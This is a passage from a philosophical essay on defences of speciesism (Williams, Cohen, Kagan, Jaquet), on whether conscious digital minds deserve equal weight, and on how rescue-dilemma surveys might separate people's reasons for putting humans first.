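Williams defends putting humans first in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death. He argues that people who do so need only mean that humans are more important to us. He thinks critics of speciesism misunderstand them as claiming that humans are more important from the point of view of the universe. Williams replies that the universe has no point of view, so nothing could be important or unimportant to it.

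Williams imagines an invasion by intelligent but disgusting aliens who threaten to exterminate humanity. People would call on each other to stand up for human beings, and he considers this a genuine ethical appeal, like an appeal to loyalty to one's culture. If a human started weighing the aliens' case impartially, others could fairly ask which side that person was on.

Singer replies that people also ask this in wars and racial conflicts, often to silence anyone who doubts that their own side is right. A white separatist could say that white people are simply more important to him. Williams answers that racists rarely give "he's white" as a complete reason. They add false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "he's a human being" needs no addition. Williams is right about how people talk, but a racist who dropped the false claims and appealed only to loyalty would be no less racist.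 In *The Speciesism Debate*, Jeroen Hopster similarly argues that having a concept of loyalty to one's species doesn't show that we ought to act on it.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan questions whether belonging to the same species is the right kind of relationship to justify favouritism. A father and his child share a life, but two strangers on different continents share only a biological classification. Loyalty also usually adds to what we owe insiders without cancelling what we owe everyone else. A father may pay for his own child's operation and not for that of a neighbour's child, but he may not take the other child's kidney. Williams's argument therefore supports rescuing a human before a chimpanzee much better than it supports painful experiments on chimpanzees. In his review of the essay, Thomas Nagel noted that Williams didn't claim that loyalty excuses brutality.

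A person with Williams's view should expect aliens to be loyal to their own kind, as the many relativists in the rescue studies did.

### The kind a being belongs to

In a 1986 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carl Cohen called himself a speciesist and defended experiments on animals. He argued that rights are claims that members of a community of moral agents can make on one another. Humans can recognise a duty and restrain themselves, and rats can't. A man in a coma can't either, but Cohen thought the man keeps his rights because he belongs to a kind of being that can. Cohen also thought it was wrong to be cruel to a rat, even though the rat has no right against cruelty.

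Cohen needs the appeal to kinds because of a problem that Oscar Horta raises against all such defences. Whatever capacity or relationship a defender picks to set humans apart, some humans lack it. Infants can't recognise duties, and an orphan may have nobody who cares about her. If the defender then says that these humans count because they are human, he has repeated his conclusion instead of supporting it. Horta also doubts that moral agency is relevant, because it doesn't affect whether a being can suffer.

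McMahan tests the appeal to kinds by imagining a "Superchimp", a chimpanzee with the mind of a normal human adult. If moral status depends on an individual's kind, the Superchimp has no more rights than any other chimpanzee, even though it could argue with us about them. The view also gives odd results when a kind changes. Suppose scientists enhanced nearly all chimpanzees in this way. The few they missed would belong to a kind that typically reasons about morality, so they would gain full rights although nothing about them had changed.

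Cohen also has to explain why the relevant kind is the species, since a human is also a great ape and a mammal. Species can be very narrow groups. Hopster points out that biologists count the Sumatran and the Tapanuli orangutan as separate species mainly because of their genes, though hardly anyone would see a moral difference between them.

### Beings that could have been persons

Shelly Kagan's *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016) avoids the problem of kinds by looking at what each individual could have been. It explores modal personism, which gives severely impaired humans some extra weight because they could have been persons. On this view, the Superchimp gets full weight because it is a person, whatever its species.

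It is hard to say who "could have been" a person. If a woman's impairment comes from a gene she has had since conception, it is unclear whether she could have developed normally or whether a different person would have existed instead. And if a chimpanzee could have become a Superchimp with the right treatment, perhaps it could have been a person too. Kagan needs a reason to count the woman's possibility and ignore the chimpanzee's.

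Singer replies that a being's pain is equally bad whether or not the being can reason, though self-awareness can affect how much it loses by dying. Kagan could accept this about pain and keep his view about death, but he also considers a more direct challenge to Singer. Someone might hold that a human's pain counts for more because it is a human's. Kagan grants that this may be only an intuition. But he thinks Singer also relies on intuition when he draws the moral line at sentience, and so can't dismiss the speciesist's intuition as mere prejudice.

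Hopster answers that fairness and non-discrimination support Singer's principle, whereas the speciesist's draws on favouritism. He adds that a racist could also say that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man. Kagan responds to the racist that racism depends on false factual claims. Hopster's appeal to fairness seems weaker than his comparison with racism. Nearly everyone values fairness among humans, but the two sides disagree about whether fairness requires counting animals' interests equally.

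### Meat and the origins of the belief

François Jaquet tries to break this deadlock by asking where the speciesist's intuition comes from. His *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* (2019) follows a general pattern:

1. Some process explains why people hold a moral belief.
2. That process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So people aren't justified in holding the belief on that basis.

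Jaquet's process is the discomfort behind the meat paradox. Meat-eaters who dislike hurting animals can relieve this discomfort by deciding that animals matter much less than humans, whether or not that is true.

This argument is a much better use of psychology than an appeal to correlations with racism, because it explains why the cause of speciesist beliefs is unreliable. It fits the finding that speciesism rises with age among German meat-eaters but not among vegetarians. But Hopster points out that Jaquet has to show that eating meat is the *main* reason people are speciesist, and the evidence doesn't establish that. Hopster adds that Jaquet's definition of speciesism covers anyone who thinks humans differ from animals in some way that matters morally. That would include Singer, since he thinks death can be a greater loss for a human.

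Most participants in *Humans first* also favoured humans over typically advanced Atlans, who are imaginary aliens. Guilt about meat can't directly explain that preference, because people don't eat Atlans. It might help to explain why the preference for humans over monkeys was much stronger, although few Americans eat monkeys either.

Hopster suggests a broader debunking argument, that speciesist intuitions are suspect because they benefit the people who have them. But a person's belief that nobody should torture her benefits her too, and we don't usually doubt it for that reason. Vegetarians also benefit from believing that animals count equally, because the belief makes their sacrifice seem worthwhile.

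Even a successful debunking argument wouldn't show that speciesism is false. If someone decides by tossing a coin that it will rain tomorrow, she has no good reason to believe it, but it may still rain. Similarly, someone who put humans first only because she enjoys eating meat would need another reason for her view, and she might find one in Williams or Cohen.

### Silicon as a reason and silicon as evidence

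None of these three defences gives a good reason to give a digital mind less weight because of what it is made of. Suppose that Iris, the working copy of a woman's brain in the burning building, is conscious. She can recognise duties, so Cohen's argument for human rights seems to apply to her. She is a person, so Kagan's view gives her full weight. Williams's loyalty might exclude her, but it would also exclude a flesh-and-blood Atlan, so it isn't loyalty to living tissue.

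Someone who discounts Iris because of what she is made of needs a more direct argument. Many of the people De Freitas and colleagues interviewed said that being a living organism has value in itself. A tomato plant is also a living organism, so if being alive gives a woman only as much value as it gives the plant, it adds very little to her claim over that of an equally conscious machine.

Another position is that what a thing is made of is evidence about whether it feels. The main opposing view is functionalism, which holds that a mental state depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. A functionalist expects the program Iris to feel what the original woman felt, because it does everything her brain did.

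John Searle's best-known argument against the view that running the right program is enough for a mind is the Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones he receives. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that the program isn't enough, since the man is running it. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and room might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't.

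Searle thinks that brains produce minds through their particular physical powers, much as stomachs digest food. But he allows that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of something other than carbon, and he treats this as an empirical question.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that brains have no clean division between software and hardware, because what a neuron does can't be separated from its metabolism and from keeping a body alive. If consciousness depends on those processes, a computer could be very intelligent and feel nothing. Functionalists reply with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. She keeps saying that her tooth hurts, and it is hard to say when the pain would stop. Seth doubts that a chip could do everything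 a neuron does without being alive itself.

Searle and Seth disagree with functionalists about which things can feel, but they could agree about how much a feeling counts, so their view isn't substratism. They could also accept Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, which applies only to beings with the same conscious experience. The table shows what each view implies if the two beings are otherwise equal.

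| View | Nora or Iris, with nothing said about feelings | Nora or Iris, when both feel | A living alien or a machine, when both feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalist who counts feelings equally | Either | Either | Either |
| Follower of Searle or Seth who counts feelings equally | Nora | Either | Either |
| Substratist | Nora | Nora | The alien |
| Person loyal to humans | Nora | Nora | Either |

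The first column can't distinguish a substratist from someone who agrees with Seth. The second can, but only if participants accept the survey's description of Iris, and many people doubt that a computer could ever feel. The third has the further advantage of involving no human, but researchers would have to describe a machine that nobody had designed. Otherwise, a participant might choose the alien because of its origin.

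Someone convinced by Searle may be unable to imagine a program with feelings. A researcher could instead describe artificial neurons that reproduce the brain's chemistry, but the more the machine resembles a brain, the less its material differs from Nora's. If a person is certain that only living tissue can feel, researchers may have no case she finds believable with which to test whether she is also a substratist.

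### Inferring reasons from a high score

A high speciesism score is good evidence that a person ranks animals low, approves of using them, or both. It also predicts that she will give less to animal charities. But it does not reliably show why she holds these views. Cohen would presumably score high, and so would someone who had never thought about animals and liked to see the strong dominate the weak.

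Someone who accepts Singer's principle could also score fairly high. Hopster describes a respondent who thinks that similar interests count equally but that different species rarely have similar interests. A human can grieve for a child for decades or be tormented by regret, and a green sea turtle, which doesn't raise its young, probably can't. This respondent might well agree that animals always count for less, which the researcher would record as a speciesist answer.

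Well-chosen rescue dilemmas separate these reasons better. In the first two cases below, the human has been severely impaired since an accident at birth.

| Reason for putting humans first | Impaired human or equally able chimpanzee | Impaired human or Superchimp | Typical human or equally able Atlan, human rescuer | The same pair, Atlan rescuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (Williams) | Human | Human | Human | Atlan |
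| Kind (Cohen) | Human | Human | Either | Either |
| Could have been a person (Kagan) | Human | Superchimp | Either | Either |
| Humans matter more, whoever chooses | Human | Human | Human | Human |

The first case is the most familiar from the rescue studies, and the only one in which all four reasons lead to the same answer. A researcher could give high scorers all four cases and see which reason fitted each person's answers, though some people's answers would probably fit none or several.

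Even a perfect fit would leave some doubt about whether the person had held that reason all along. Hopster notes that few people other than professional ethicists have reflected on the principles involved, and that answering a questionnaire may lead people to revise their views. Someone who gives Williams's answers the first time she reads about an Atlan may be applying a principle she has always followed, or she may have come up with it while answering.
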